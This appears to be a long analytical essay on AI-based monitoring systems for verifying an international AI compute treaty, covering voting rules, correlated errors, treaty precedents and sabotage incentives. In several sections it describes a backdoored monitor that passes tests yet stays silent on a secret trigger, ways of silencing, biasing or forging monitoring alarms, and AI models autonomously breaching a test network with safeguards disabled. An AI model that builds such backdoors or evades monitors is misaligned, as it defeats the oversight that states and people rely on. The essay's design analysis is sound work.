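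This is a bad tradeoff for a state worried about false accusations. Among the 10,000 runs, the two systems would catch 84 violations instead of 81, but they would make 62 false accusations instead of 4. More than four in ten joint accusations would be false, even though B's own system had supported every one.

Adding more systems to a vote reduces errors only up to a point. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models each system's judgement as the sum of a part that all the systems share and a part of its own. Voting averages out the separate parts but not the shared one. In this model, if each system misses 10 per cent of violations and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote among an unlimited number of systems would still miss about 4.5 per cent.

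Li and Hai also let the correlation differ between good and bad cases. The example uses 0.3 for both false alarms and misses, but two real systems might share most of their false alarms and few of their misses, which would be the worst combination for a unanimity rule. When Li and Hai chose thresholds for committees drawn from 28 language models, about four fifths of the improvement over majority voting came from accounting for how serious each kind of mistake was, and the rest came from modelling the correlation.

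### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why two teams' errors are usually not independent, even if the teams never communicate. They imagined a large population of programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it, which is high for hard inputs.

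If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the programs will receive gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

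For a case with only two inputs, suppose that 80 per cent of violations are plain runs over the cap and 20 per cent are runs that B has split between two data centres. A program misses a plain run with probability 2 per cent and a split run with probability 42 per cent, which averages out at the familiar 10 per cent. Two separately written programs both miss a violation with probability

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.56 per cent,

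compared with 1 per cent under independence. In terms of the earlier formula, ρ is about 0.28, although nobody copied anything from anybody.

The programs are still independent in the narrower sense that, once A knows a run was split, learning that one program missed it does not change the chance that the other did too. But if A knows only that one program missed a violation, there is an 84 per cent chance that the run was split, so the chance that the other program also missed it is about 36 per cent rather than 10.

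A third program of the same kind helps less than in the table, because two-of-three voting would miss 7.7 per cent of these violations instead of 2.8 per cent. If more than half of all possible programs failed on split runs, adding voters would worsen the results on those runs, because the majority would usually be wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee gave a larger example in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. When some inputs were harder than others, to the degree they thought reasonable, it took seventeen programs to reach that level. They had little data on how much difficulty varies in real software, so the figure of seventeen is only illustrative.

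They also doubted that a single correlation could describe such errors. The correlation ρ summarises how often two programs fail together, but it doesn't determine how often three do. Calculating the error rate of a 2-of-3 rule requires knowing more about which inputs are hard.

### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what would happen if the teams had to work in different ways. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one team uses method L and the other uses method P, the formula becomes

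P(both fail) = E[θ_L] × E[θ_P] + Cov(θ_L, θ_P).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose method L reads computing logs and has the miss rates from the last example, while method P measures electric power at every site. Method P is good at adding up the parts of a split run but worse at recognising a plain one. Each method misses 10 per cent of violations overall.

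| Share of violations missed | Plain runs (80%) | Split runs (20%) | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, method L | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| One program, method P | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Both of two programs, method L | 0.04% | 17.64% | 3.56% |
| Both programs, one of each method | 0.24% | 0.84% | 0.36% |

Both systems in the mixed pair miss the same violation only 0.36 per cent of the time. That is about a third of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent, and a tenth of the rate for two log readers. Rival states might get some of this variety without trying, since their engineers have different training and tools. They could get more by agreeing to use different measurements.

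But variety reduces misses only if either system may act alone. Under a unanimity rule, the mixed pair would miss 10 + 10 − 0.36 = 19.64 per cent of violations, more than two log readers would. Variety does reduce false alarms under this rule, so designers who use it should want systems that mistake different honest runs for violations.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that three different methods under a 2-of-3 rule can do worse than three copies of one program. For example, suppose three rare kinds of violation each make up 5 per cent of the total. One system always misses kinds 1 and 2, another misses kinds 2 and 3, and the last misses kinds 1 and 3. Each system alone misses 10 per cent of violations, but the vote misses 15 per cent because two of the three systems miss each kind.

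Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The formulas also describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written, while a treaty would depend on one particular pair, which the states would have to test. By the 3/n rule for random checks, they would need 7,500 honest test runs with no joint false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.04 per cent.

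### A system that never reports its own maker

The analysis so far assumes that both systems are built to give the right answer. Suppose instead that B builds its system never to report violations by B. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) treats the same behaviour in radio sensors as an "Always-No" attack.

Under a unanimity rule, the probability of catching a violation by B is now 0.9 × 0 = 0. Improving A's system makes no difference, because two systems that must agree cannot catch more violations than the worse one catches alone. If A had built an honest system, the agreement would still bind A, because B's system would report A's violations as usual and the pair would catch 81 per cent of them.

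If B's system never reported violations, A could easily expose it by staging some as a test. An honestly built system with a miss rate of 10 per cent would have only a one in ten billion chance of missing ten independent test cases in a row. But a system with a backdoor could pass all ten tests and stay silent only when B used its secret trigger. Checking for false alarms would not help A either, since staying silent produces none.

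Adding a third system, built by state C, restores detection under a 2-of-3 rule if C is willing to report B. A's and C's systems then have to agree, which gives the error rates of an honest pair, 0.04 per cent false alarms and 19 per cent misses. In general, a rule that requires k systems to agree can detect B's violations only if at least k systems will report B. A third system would not help under a unanimity rule like the one in Cankaya's sealed room, or if C built it from B's AI model and it inherited the backdoor.

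A may be partisan too. If A's system always reports a violation by B and B's never does, their votes cancel out and C's system alone decides every case, with 2 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses. Adding systems from two more honest outsiders and requiring three of the five to agree would bring the rates back to 0.12 per cent and 2.8 per cent, because the majority of the three outsiders' systems would then decide each case.

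Without a third system, A can recover detection only if its own system may act alone. That system would again detect 90 per cent of the violations, but A could also invent one.

### Cases without a right answer, and rates that owners can change

A system can raise a false alarm only if the question it is judging has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main metaphysical assumption behind the mathematics of majority voting. Some disputes about AI don't have one. If a treaty doesn't define whether a run that stops and restarts is one run or two, neither system is wrong when they disagree about it, and a and m have no meaning for that case. A unanimity rule will clear the run whenever the systems disagree, so the accused party gets its preferred interpretation without having to argue for it.

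Correct programs can disagree even when the definition is precise. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, proved that programs which compare rounded results can't be guaranteed to agree. If a run comes out almost exactly at the cap, one program may round to just above it and the other to just below, with no bug in either. The two states could agree to treat a narrow band around the cap as compliant, but the edge of the band would have the same problem.

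The formulas also treat the mix of inputs as fixed, but a state that plans to cheat chooses its own inputs. If B learned that log readers often miss violations in split runs, it would split every run. Two log readers under a unanimity rule would then miss 66 per cent of B's violations instead of 16 per cent.

Finally, each owner can change its system's error rates. A typical system computes a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also accuses more honest runs. Suppose the scores for honest runs and for violations follow two bell curves of equal width, and one threshold gives the example's 2 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses. A lower threshold could give 14 per cent false alarms and 1.2 per cent misses. If both states used it and their errors were independent, a unanimity rule would produce 2 per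 cent false alarms and 2.4 per cent misses, compared with 10 per cent misses for either system alone at its original setting.

So two states that both want an accurate result can avoid most of the misses that unanimity seems to cause. Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members share the same objectives and differ only in judgement. But B might prefer to raise its threshold until its system flagged only one honest run in 10,000 as a violation, and defend the choice as protection against false accusations. On the same bell curves, B's system would then miss 65 per cent of violations.

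## Incentives to veto, to bias and to sabotage

State B could avoid a finding against itself by raising its own system's threshold for flagging a violation. It could also have that system clear every run, unplug it, or break into A's system. How much B gains from each depends largely on the default outcome when the two systems disagree or one doesn't report.

### Three defaults

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 training runs are violations. Each of two systems raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of honest runs and misses 10 per cent of violations, and their errors are independent. Even if both owners are honest, the systems will disagree on about 388 honest runs and 18 violations.

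If nothing happens when the two systems disagree, the accused party has a veto. Suppose all the runs are B's, and B's system clears every one. A will soon become suspicious, because its own system flags 288 runs and an honest second system would have confirmed about 85 of them. But the agreement gives A no remedy, so B can keep cheating as long as A prefers a broken agreement to none.

A disagreement could instead trigger an investigation. B would then gain only a delay from its veto, and would put its effort into stalling the investigators. But even two systems built honestly would cause 406 investigations, and only about one in 22 would concern a real violation. A could also build a system that flagged everything, so that its investigators could enter B's data centres whenever A liked. The two states could set a yearly quota, or make the accuser pay for investigations that found nothing,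 though either measure would also discourage some justified alarms.

Under a reversed default, a consequence follows unless all the parties agree to stop it. Since A can refuse to stop it, A can punish B without B's agreement, as under a 1-of-2 rule. This prevents B from escaping punishment by denying a true accusation, but it also leaves B unprotected against a false one.

### The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal

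The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Diplomats designed it so that, after a complaint of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could have blocked the return of sanctions if it had required a new one.

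Under Resolution 2231, the Council voted on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, rather than on whether to reimpose them (UN News, 2025). Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions then returned unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A state that opposed the sanctions therefore couldn't veto their return, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* points out.

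France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent such a notification on 28 August 2025. Nine of the Council's 15 members voted against keeping the sanctions lifted, four voted in favour and two abstained. The sanctions returned in late September, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025). Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them, so the reversed default changed the outcome.

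The two sides then argued about whether the three countries had been entitled to use the clause. According to a letter circulated at the United Nations (2025), the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute procedure. The three replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. The United Nations record of the Council meeting shows that China's representative spoke of major disagreements over the invocation, while Britain's said the resolution required only a notification. Iran, Russia and China continued to treat the sanctions as void. Sanctions work only if states apply them, so the clause settled much less than its drafters had hoped.

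The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger the clause for restoring UN sanctions on 20 August 2020. In its letter to the United Nations (2020), it argued that it still had the right to do so because Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant. Most Security Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action. If a machine had been set to restore the sanctions on receiving a participant's digital signature, the American signature would have worked unless somebody had already revoked the American key. Anyone who automates such a clause has to decide beforehand when a state loses its key and who can revoke it.

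The clause was also due to expire on 18 October 2025. Because it took 30 days to take effect, the three countries had to invoke it by mid-September or lose the chance. Such a deadline gives an accuser a reason to act on a doubtful case.

### How a unanimity rule can convict the innocent

Judged by error rates alone, a unanimity rule protects an honest state well because two systems seldom raise the same false alarm. Using a model of juries, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this protection can weaken when voters consider how the others will vote.

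Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of 12 jurors privately receives a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. All of them want the correct verdict and would convict if they were at least 90 per cent sure of guilt. A single vote against conviction acquits the defendant.

If every juror followed their own clue, the jury would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion, but it would acquit 93 per cent of the guilty. However, a juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other 11 all vote to convict. In that case 11 clues point to guilt and one to innocence, so the odds of guilt are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The juror should therefore ignore the clue and vote to convict.

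If every juror reasoned this way, all 12 would convict regardless of the evidence, and their votes would tell nobody anything. The stable result lies in between. A juror with an innocent clue votes to convict with some probability σ, chosen so that 11 votes to convict would leave that juror exactly 90 per cent sure. This requires

((0.8 + 0.2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8σ))¹¹ = 36,

which gives σ ≈ 0.58. The jury now convicts 0.7 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 65 per cent of guilty ones.

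Jurors who needed only seven votes out of 12 to convict would have no reason to ignore their clues. They would convict 0.4 per cent of the innocent and acquit 1.9 per cent of the guilty, and both rates are higher under unanimity. A larger jury doesn't help, because the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity approaches 0.8 per cent instead of zero as the number of jurors grows.

Real juries differ from this model because a single dissenter usually causes a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both features and supports unanimity. If an acquittal must also be unanimous, a juror's vote matters when the other 11 want to acquit as well as when they want to convict, so jurors who consider when their vote matters are no longer pushed only towards conviction. Opening an investigation when two monitoring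 systems disagree has much the same effect as a mistrial.

### Whether the jury result applies to machines

Suppose an honest owner can override its own system before the votes are counted. In the example, 1 per cent of runs are violations. If the owner's system clears a run that every other system flags, the chance of a violation is 4.4 per cent with two systems, 68 per cent with three and 99 per cent with four. With two systems, the owner therefore has no reason to override. An owner who wanted to be 90 per cent sure of a violation would override its own system's result, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do, only if there were at least four systems, and more would be needed if the systems' errors were correlated.

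So the result mostly doesn't apply to two rivals voting on routine runs, but it could apply to a run already under suspicion. If the chance of a violation were 50 per cent after a whistleblower's report, it would be 82 per cent after the two systems disagreed.

Owners are more likely to make this choice when they set the threshold at which a system raises an alarm. An owner who knows another system must confirm every alarm can accept a lower threshold. If both owners coordinate, lowering the threshold is an improvement, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

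If an accusation requires both systems to raise an alarm, the owners can underestimate how often the pair will accuse honest states. Suppose each owner lowers its threshold until its system gives false alarms on 14 per cent of honest runs, believing that the other has kept to 2 per cent. Each would expect the pair to accuse 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.28 per cent of honest runs. The true figure would be 2 per cent if the errors were independent, and 5.6 per cent if they had a correlation of 0.3. The owners could avoid this by telling each other their thresholds, but a state that knows the other's exact threshold can cheat just below it.

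The analysis so far assumes that both owners want the right answer, but an accused state often doesn't. Under a unanimity rule, A's alarms have no effect until B's system agrees. If B's system confirms only what B can't deny, A loses nothing by flagging every run. B's system then determines every outcome, and A's alarms are no use as evidence for third parties.

### Neglect and overconfidence

An owner can also weaken a system without meaning to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

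First, an added part can disable the others. Sagan's example is an airliner on which 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, disable every other engine. If each engine failed on 10 per cent of flights, an unrealistically high rate, a plane with one engine would crash on 10 per cent of flights, one with two engines on 8.2 per cent, and one with three on 11.5 per cent. The third engine's risk of disabling the others outweighs its benefit as a spare. A third machine in Cankaya's sealed room could do similar damage, since it would handle B's secrets and could leak them.

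Sagan's second reason is that people shirk, taking less care when they believe someone else is also checking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had helped review. It crashed, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down.

The third is overconfidence. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's account of the Challenger disaster of 1986. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber ring from sealing a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, and four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer wanted to postpone the launch. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second ring, but the cold disabled both rings.

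Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning rather than a proof, because nobody had published data on how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, in which case a force of six would stop about 91 per cent of attacks.

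Two guards would stop 84 per cent of attacks under Sagan's assumption and 87 per cent under Bunn's, so the choice of model makes little difference for a pair. If neither guard slackened, they would stop 94 per cent. Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Insiders who joined the guard force made the policy backfire, and shirking made the backfire worse. Overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the site more exposed to one. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests whether the argument is consistent rather than whether guards behave this way.

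Rivals are probably less prone to shirking than colleagues, since neither wants to rely on the other's system. They are more likely to neglect the parts they share, such as the optical splitter or the written specification, because each may assume that the other has checked them thoroughly. Overconfidence seems the greater danger, because a government that would not allow a risky training run under one monitoring system might allow it under two, even if both had the same blind spot.

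### When sabotage pays

A state can also attack the other side's monitoring system. Let G be what it gains by cheating unseen, C what exposure would cost it, and q the chance that others trace the sabotage back to it. If exposure also wipes out the gain, sabotage pays when

(1 − q)G > qC,

or equivalently when q < G/(G + C). If exposure would cost four times as much as the state stands to gain, sabotage pays as long as the chance of being identified is below 20 per cent.

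The model leaves out the possibility that a state keeps its gain even after exposure. Such a state compares G with qC, so in the same example its rival would need a 25 per cent chance of identifying it instead of 20 per cent. Governments also don't know q, and they disagree about how damaging exposure would be. The model is useful mainly for comparing voting rules, because the rule determines which system is worth attacking.

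Under a unanimity rule, silencing one system blocks enforcement. B can block a finding against itself without attacking anything, by switching off its own system and claiming a fault. If any one system can trigger the penalty, silencing one doesn't help B while another still works, but a single forged alarm is enough to penalize a state. The table assumes that B controls only its own system and that every other system would correctly report what A and B had done.

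| Rule | Other systems B must silence to escape a true finding | Other systems B must corrupt to frame A |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1 | 0 |
| Two of three | 1 | 1 |
| All of three | 0 | 2 |
| Three of five | 2 | 2 |

With n systems, the two numbers always add up to n − 1, so changing how many systems must agree increases one kind of protection only by reducing the other. To improve both, the states have to add systems that are hard to corrupt in the same way as the others.

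Silencing a system also has to work for longer than forging an alarm, because B must keep the system silent for as long as it cheats. If A has a 10 per cent chance of tracing the interference in any given month, it has a 72 per cent chance of doing so within a year. A forged alarm has to work only once, and if the penalty is quick and irreversible, a later discovery comes too late. Delaying the penalty gives investigators time to find the forgery, but it also gives a real cheat time to finish.

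An outsider, such as a third state harmed by the agreement's limits, may want the agreement to fail. It can block enforcement by silencing one system if both must agree, or trigger enforcement by forging an alarm in one system if either can act alone, and let the two rivals blame each other.

### Counting silence as a violation

The states could agree to treat a silent system as an alarm. If A's device in B's data centre stopped reporting, B would be presumed to have broken the agreement. B would then gain nothing by cutting its cable, and would have a strong reason to protect the device from everyone else.

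If a missing report counts as a violation, state A could frame state B by switching off its own device, and an outsider could do the same by breaking it. Ordinary faults would also look like violations. A device that reports every hour and works 99.9 per cent of the time will miss about nine reports a year. The states could allow a day's silence before it counted as a violation, which would excuse most faults but let a cheating state go unobserved for up to a day each time.

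A fairer rule would hold whichever state controlled the failed part responsible for the silence. B controls the power supply and the building, and A controls the device. In Cankaya's design, the splitters show each side what the other's equipment is sending, so the two states could at least tell a dead device from a cut cable. If the cause were less clear, silence might lead to an inspection, with a penalty only if the host refused to admit the inspectors.

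None of this affects a system that keeps running and sends false reports. If silence counts against B, B will have its system report every hour that all is well.

### Cheats who must not be seen

Most of these rules are meant to make cheating visible, so that fear of exposure deters it. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell formally defined this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants in a joint computation would follow its rules, or that they would do anything to break them. Protecting against the second kind of participant was very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell described an adversary in between, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, and thought that many political and diplomatic settings were like this.

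A protocol meets their definition if anyone who tries to cheat is caught with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor. The probability has to be conditional on cheating, because a party that cheats in 1 per cent of its runs can be caught in at most 1 per cent of them.

The main example uses two scrambled copies of a computation. One party prepares both, and the other opens one at random to check it, then uses the remaining copy. If the first party has tampered with one copy, the second has a one in two chance of opening it, so ε, the probability of detection, is 1/2. If there are ten copies and the second party opens nine, ε is 9/10. A state uses the same method when it delivers ten copies of a monitoring device and lets its rival take nine apart.

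Replacing q with ε in the sabotage model gives how much a state must stand to lose from exposure to be deterred from cheating. With two copies, the loss must exceed the gain from cheating, while with ten, a ninth of that gain is enough. Moderate checks can therefore work well against a state that has a lot to lose from exposure.

Aumann and Lindell stress that their guarantee doesn't prevent successful cheating. A state that no longer cares about exposure, perhaps because it plans to leave the agreement next month, can cheat and keep what it gains. Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol never accuse an honest party. Cryptography can guarantee this when cheating means breaking the protocol's own rules, but no monitoring system can guarantee it when the dispute is over the purpose of a training run.

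A party that catches a cheat may still be unable to convince anyone else. In 2012 the cryptographers Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi extended the idea so that the honest party gets a proof that outsiders can check. Rivals need this more than most people do, because C depends mainly on how other governments react.

### Falling costs of attack

The sabotage model leaves out the expense of the attack itself and assumes that every attempt succeeds. These simplifications mattered when a serious intrusion needed a skilled team and months of work, because the expense and the risk of failure deterred some attackers, but AI is now reducing both.

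On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the hardest simulated company network that the British institute had built. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April.

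GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A company network is also more like the office network where engineers would write, test and update a monitoring system than like a sealed room with no outside connection or a recording device with no software. But an attacker who got into the office network might not need to enter the sealed room.

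If an attack succeeds with probability s and the attacker is identified with probability q, sabotage is worthwhile when s(1 − q)G > qC. Here G is the gain from succeeding without being identified, and C is the loss from being identified, whether or not the attack succeeds. This ignores the resources used in the attack. When C is four times G, an attacker that succeeds a quarter of the time is deterred once q passes 6 per cent, while one that always succeeds is deterred only once q passes 20 per cent. The defender therefore has to get better at identifying attackers as their tools improve.

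Cheap tools probably make it harder for A to tell whether B was behind an intrusion. The same evidence points much less clearly to B when dozens of states and criminal groups could have carried it out for very little money than when only two states could have.

Defenders can use the same models to attack their own systems first and repair the flaws they find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. Two rivals might each let the other's models attack a test copy of a monitoring system before they install it. But a state that found a serious flaw that way could keep it secret for later use.

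### Sabotage as a means of enforcement

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage enforces restraint. They argued that a superpower would not let a rival use a lead in AI to gain lasting dominance. It would threaten to disrupt the rival's project first, by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain such dominance. MAIM doesn't need an agreement, unlike Plan A's mutual power to destroy data centres, which the two countries would set up by treaty.

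Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI development lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, because red lines are unclear, each side sees little of the other's work, and attacks are hard to attribute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so the state must know how close the rival is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a similar assumption in proposals to stop AI projects by force, namely that outsiders can detect some level of progress at which an attack would still prevent AI smarter than humans.

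In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. Their prediction about governments is plausible, but it doesn't tell a government when to act. Trusted monitoring systems could help by showing how far a rival's project has progressed.

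Monitoring and MAIM conflict in one respect. An agreement that relies on monitoring systems needs sabotage to be difficult to carry out and easy to trace, while MAIM needs covert sabotage to be easy to carry out and difficult to trace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The states could protect the monitoring systems more heavily than the data centres around them, and treaty bans on interfering with monitors make a similar distinction. But a monitor in a data centre depends on the building's power and cabling, so an attack on the AI project could easily stop the monitor from reporting too. If a failure to report counts as a violation, the state that was attacked would have to answer for it.

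## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail together

The earlier example assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two systems' errors, which multiplied joint false accusations by about 16. Nobody has measured the actual correlation for monitoring systems built by rival states. But since the 1980s researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail together, and they have recently done the same for AI models.

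### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of the conjecture behind N-version programming. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to the same specification without discussing it with each other.

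The program was part of an imaginary missile defence system. It read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

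The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In more than half of those cases at least three versions failed, and in two cases eight did.

Programs written 3,000 miles apart, in Virginia and Irvine, still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. The correlation between their errors was about 0.59, twice the figure in the earlier example.

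Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more versions. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

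### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming done properly. They said the problem was too small, the testing was inadequate, and the rules for keeping programmers apart were too loose. Avizienis thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In an experiment he ran later, six teams wrote programs in six languages from a 64-page specification. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

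Knight and Leveson's best point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* was that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, so an experiment has to count joint failures. The critics had not published that count for their six programs. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page specification prescribed so many algorithms and intermediate results that all six programs had practically the same design.

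Knight and Leveson were right on the question they tested, and later experiments have supported their result. But the critics' objections to their method had some merit. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and others in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures led to far fewer joint failures.

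Specifying a treaty's checks in great detail would make two honest systems agree more often, but partly by giving both the same design, including any mistakes in it.

### How much extra versions help

Shared faults reduce the benefit of extra versions but don't remove it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one.

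NASA led a further study, in which four universities produced 20 versions of a program. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). The team included Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. According to figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, a single version failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.02 per cent. The team also concluded that the versions didn't fail independently, although the vote failed only about twice as often as it would have if they had.

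Much larger samples became available when programmers began submitting solutions to online contests. Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla analysed tens of thousands of these programs. Almeida and colleagues repeated their method and added programs written by 14 AI models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input, just as a unanimity rule produces a false accusation only if every system wrongly reports the same violation.

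The table shows the failure rate of a single program divided by that of a pair. One contest problem, 3n+1, is to find the length of a sequence of numbers. The other, Factovisors, is to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another.

| Pair of programs | 3n+1, when a single program fails once in 10,000 inputs | Factovisors, when a single program fails once in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
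| Both written by people | 168 | 212 |
| Both written by AI | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairing a person's program with an AI's worked best on both problems. On 3n+1, people's programs often failed on inputs that the commercial AI models' programs nearly always got right. For some groups of programs, the mixed pair did better than independence would predict, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible in theory. On Factovisors, however, the best pair was still about 250 times worse than independence would predict. The exact multiples are uncertain because, at such low failure rates, a single remaining fault can dominate the result.

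A state that wants its system to make different mistakes from its rival's might therefore have people write the code if it knows the rival is using AI. It could also choose a programming language unlike its rival's. Among the human-written programs, pairing C++ with Java or Pascal usually helped more than pairing it with C, a closely related language.

### Versions written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated Knight and Leveson's test with programs written by AI, which makes it the most relevant experiment if both states use AI to write their monitoring software. The 429 joint failures mentioned earlier come from this experiment. Five coding systems, using 23 different models, made 69 attempts at the missile-defence program, and 48 passed the acceptance test. More than half of the 48 never failed on the million inputs that followed.

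Many of the others made the same mistake in geometry. To find out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. They should have calculated the smallest circle that contains the points, which can have a much shorter radius. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

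In 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems, both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of these pairs, a correlation of 1, and their failures had no positive correlation in another 50. An average correlation would therefore be a poor guide for two states, since they would have only one pair of systems, and its correlation could be at either extreme.

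Voting still reduced failures. A majority of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs in a million, about a third as many as a single program. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

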